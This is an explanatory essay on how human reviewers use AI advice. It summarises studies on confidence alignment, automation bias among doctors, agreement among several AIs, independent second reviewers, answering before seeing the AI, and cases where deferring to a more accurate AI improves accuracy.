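Even well-calibrated AI confidence can be hard to use if it fits badly with what the person already believes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) study this fit, which they call alignment, in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They consider an AI aligned with a person if an outcome is always at least as likely when both are more confident in it. Unlike confidence alignment, this doesn't require either one's confidence to move towards the other's.

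Researchers had 703 people play a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and then saw the AI's calibrated estimate of the chance that it was red. To make the AI's estimates fit one group's own judgements less well, the researchers showed that group too few red cards when red was more likely than the AI's estimate suggested, and too many when it was less likely. In rounds where players' first guesses tended to be poor, this group did much worse than the groups with a better fit, by at least 0.15 on the researchers' measure of performance.

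For another group, the researchers kept the misleading cards but adjusted the AI's confidence, using records of earlier players' confidence and the cards drawn. This improved performance by 0.02, only a small part of the loss. To do the same for a reviewer, an employer would need a record of how sure she was before seeing the AI's output, and of whether she or the AI turned out to be right. If her confidence later moved closer to the AI's, the adjustment would no longer fit.

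### What helps reviewers

The most direct evidence supports giving reviewers a separate signal about which answers are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

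The trial can't show whether the case ratings or the general accuracy figure made the difference. The ratings are the more likely cause, because a doctor can't use a general figure to identify which three recommendations are wrong. The ratings may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers planted these errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

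Several AIs that agree can make matters worse. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people predicted incomes, reoffending and whether speed-daters would want to meet again, with advice from one, three or five AIs. In two of the three tasks, people made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one. Five AIs brought no clear gain over one in any task. The table shows how people with three AIs reacted when most of the AIs disagreed with their first answer.

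| | All three AIs agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes: kept own right answer | 21% | 60% |
| Incomes: switched to the AIs' right answer | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending: kept own right answer | 42% | 75% |
| Reoffending: switched to the AIs' right answer | 54% | 31% |
| Dating: kept own right answer | 32% | 65% |
| Dating: switched to the AIs' right answer | 59% | 37% |

A dissenting AI made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Giving unanimous advice more weight is reasonable, but these AIs were decision trees trained on the same 500 examples, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Someone who asks three chatbots may have the same problem, since companies train them on much of the same text.

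The same goes for a second human check. If two reviewers each miss a quarter of the errors independently, together they miss only one in sixteen, but if they miss the same errors, they still miss a quarter. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision or the AI's stated confidence before deciding. None of these trials tested a second human reviewer, so the case for adding one rests on this calculation.

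The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is weaker than one might expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and others in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether the doctors saw its opinion before or after giving their own. The dermatologists answered first and still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. In the income-guessing experiment, people's self-confidence drifted although they always answered first. The main benefit of answering first may be that it leaves a record, so an employer can see how often a reviewer abandons a right answer.

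Feedback reduced the drift in self-confidence when people guessed incomes, but many reviewers never learn whether an approved decision was right. An employer could supply feedback by rechecking a random sample or by slipping in cases with known errors. The second method would also measure how many errors each reviewer catches.

Showing people the AI's calibrated confidence helped them guess cities from photos, but developers can do this only if they have calibrated confidence estimates. A warning that the AI overclaims is a poor substitute, because people who saw one also rejected more correct advice. Paying people and giving them feedback made them reject more wrong answers to puzzles, but did not clearly reduce the harm those answers did. A reviewer with a daily quota has the opposite incentive, because approving a case is quicker than questioning it.

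### When deferring is right

Reviewers would sometimes do better to overrule the AI less often, though all these remedies are based on the idea that they should overrule it more wisely. The dermatologists were right 82.6% of the time, but would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the AI. They corrected 31 of its 92 mistakes, but ended up wrong on 67 questions it had got right.

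Other trials had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had access to a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In the trial by Everett and others, doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

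The same advice follows from Li and Steyvers' theory in the extreme case where a person's answers are no better than guesses. She should always take the AI's answers, however poorly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AI that lowers her doubts helps her, provided it is more accurate than she is.

A good test score doesn't guarantee that a model will be as accurate on new patients. The dermatology questions came from public collections that the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, the same kind of model with the same search tools was right only 62% of the time, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer questions offered no options to choose from. Doctors in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask questions, which gives them information that a written case leaves out. Accuracy scores also count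 every mistake equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than misnaming a harmless rash.

A reviewer who defers to a better system may be making the right choice, but her approval is then not a second check. If she accepts everything and the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 decisions, she approves all 20 errors. An organisation that accepts that error rate could let the AI's routine decisions through without her approval, and have her judge a random sample before she sees the AI's decisions. Those decisions would then not influence her judgement, and a rise in disagreements would be an early sign that the AI had become less accurate.
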